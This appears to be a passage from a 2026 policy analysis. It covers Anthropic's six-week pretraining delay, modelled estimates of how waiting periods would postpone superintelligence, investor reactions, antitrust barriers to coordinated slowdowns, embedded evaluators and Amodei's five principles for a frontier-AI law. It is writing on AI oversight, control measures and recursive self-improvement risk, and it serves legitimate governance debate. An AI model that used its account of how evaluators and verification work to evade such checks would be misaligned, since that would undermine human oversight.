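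The terms of the 2023 promise were stricter than anything Anthropic did in the autumn. The promise may have encouraged the company to add safeguards before launching new models, but Anthropic isn't known to have paused any training while it was in force, and both of the 2026 pauses came after the company had removed it. A promise made years in advance has to hold whatever competitors do, whereas a company deciding on a short delay knows roughly how far ahead it is and how much of that lead it can give up.

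### How six weeks shrinks to two or three days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect is small because the delay doesn't apply to the rest of Anthropic's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

Researchers can keep testing new methods in smaller experiments and can use some of the chips that the big training run would have occupied. When the run starts in January, it will include whatever they have learned in the meantime. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them if it had been ready six weeks earlier.

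Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the new model would let researchers work 10% faster than the current one does. If they get it 42 days late, they lose about four days' work. If the extra chips let them work 5% faster during the delay, they gain back about two days. The next generation of models is therefore only about two days late.

The same delay would set research back further if AI did more of it. If the new model doubled the researchers' speed, getting it six weeks late would put them behind by six weeks of work at the old speed, which they could make up in three weeks at the new speed. This calculation is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model.

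A 14-day wait could achieve more than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would postpone superintelligence. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
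|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
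| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days because companies have to wait again for each new model. But the total delay is shorter than the total wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. A company then loses 12 days' work at the old speed during each 60-day wait, which takes ten days to make up at the new speed. Over ten models, it would wait 600 days in total and lose about 100.

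Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hopes for. If the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the wait for each model, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for every model.

All these figures depend on guesses about how quickly AI will take over AI research. Lifland's also assume that companies keep the wait in place throughout, and the estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. Amodei proposes a wait only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by making many small upgrades, none of which looked significant by itself. If only Anthropic waited, other companies could also keep advancing the frontier.

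Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to about 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 was a fairer figure than 50.

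### How investors and rivals reacted

Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before it announced the delay. On 30 November, the day of the announcement, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The day's rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value.

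The delay may not have caused the rise. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan writes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were overblown, but investors may have bought shares because of them. Other investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortable with its lead.

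One day's trading isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a listed AI company can announce a six-week delay without its share price collapsing. Investors could react very differently to a year's delay, because it would threaten the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for its computing.

The Reuters report treats the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure. Competition could explain the gap just as well, since Anthropic might accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

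OpenAI has no public share price to show how investors reacted to the model's cancellation. It lowered its fundraising target in the autumn, but it isn't clear whether the cancellation contributed to that decision.

Anthropic's rivals supported slowing down in general but didn't clearly match its delay. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. The next day, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits, but neither is known to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic.

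Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right, the delay will set Anthropic's research back by only a few days. It would then hurt Anthropic mainly by making customers wait longer for its next product, and the safety benefit would depend much more on what Anthropic did with the six weeks than on the delay itself.

### Publicity, and who should decide

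Some people suspected from the start that Anthropic's appeals were a way of attracting attention. The company had already called for a slowdown in June, days after confidentially filing to go public. Scientific American reported that sceptics thought the call could be a business strategy to encourage regulation while Anthropic continued to race. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

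The November delay raised similar doubts. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false.

Anthropic's training plans from before November would settle the question if an outside evaluator could see and report on them. The staff moves are harder to explain as publicity, because Anthropic could have announced a delay without moving senior people off its most valuable work. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, so its record doesn't justify accepting or dismissing everything it says. Amodei's strategy also depends on publicity, since rivals can't copy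 a practice they haven't heard of.

Another objection is that a company shouldn't decide such things at all. If it misjudges the danger, people who never agreed to the risk could die. Lifland thinks a flawed government process would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

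Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that society "must have a say". But until a law exists, a company that refuses to choose a slower pace is in effect choosing a faster one. The argument is therefore a good reason to pass a law, but not to criticise the six-week delay. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise shows the problem more clearly, because the company made that promise to the public and could withdraw it without the public's agreement.

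### What rivals would need in order to match a delay

Competition law is one obstacle. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether the agreement did any good. In 1969 the government sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete to develop pollution controls, and they settled the same year. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models could look similar, even though its purpose would be to protect people.

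Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that competitors couldn't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making much the same claim.

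Some agreements would be legal. Courts are more lenient towards shared technical standards and some joint research, and companies may jointly lobby for a law that binds them all. Each company can also slow down on its own and hope that others do the same, as long as they haven't agreed to do so.

If companies want to agree explicitly on pace, the safest course would be for Congress to pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision, and officials used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. But that law is mainly meant to increase supply, so it might not cover an agreement to slow development. Any exemption should be narrow, because companies could use meetings about safety to keep out newcomers or fix prices.

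This is why the second of Amodei's three proposed steps depends on government support. Anthropic could invite evaluators in on its own, but it couldn't safely negotiate a speed limit with OpenAI.

The companies would also need to know whether their rivals were keeping an agreement. Checking this is the main purpose of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors inside some banks. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

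Within about a month, a rival followed Anthropic in letting evaluators in, much more clearly than it did in delaying training. Letting evaluators in takes less time than a delay and gives up less of a lead. The evaluators' reports could still make a later slowdown easier by giving each company better evidence of what the other was doing.

A promise about large pretraining runs would be easier to check than a 14-day wait. Such a run keeps an enormous number of chips busy for weeks, so an evaluator who could see the company's computing records would almost certainly notice it. The wait is harder to verify because safety researchers may use the model during that time, and some of what they learn could also make the next model more capable. Evaluators would need to look at what people asked the model to do, and the company would have to let them report a violation promptly.

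Even perfect cooperation between American companies could last only as long as their lead over China. Better protection of model weights, one purpose of Anthropic's delay, would help preserve that lead, because a country that could steal the best American models would catch up no matter how fast American companies developed them.

In September, the United States and China arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. The hotline might help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. An agreement on pace would need a way to check what large data centers in both countries were doing.

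Amodei wants to pursue such cooperation while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the November essay has too little about China, since it seems to imply that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five main parts:

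1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
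4. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved enough to match.

The rules on training and internal use would also cover models that a company never plans to release, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. The last principle would make something like Anthropic's old promise to pause a legal duty for every frontier company in the country. That would remove Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning the promise, at least with respect to American competitors.

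Amodei wants a federal law to be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Companies that complied would also remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period, but wants a longer one. He disagrees with Amodei about thresholds, because officials would have to judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its capabilities, and the science of measuring either is still weak. He would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Officials could measure computing power more easily, although better research methods would gradually let companies do more under the same cap.

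The essay is also stricter than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. A better test of the company's position than either essay will be whether its next draft lets officials stop a training run before that point.
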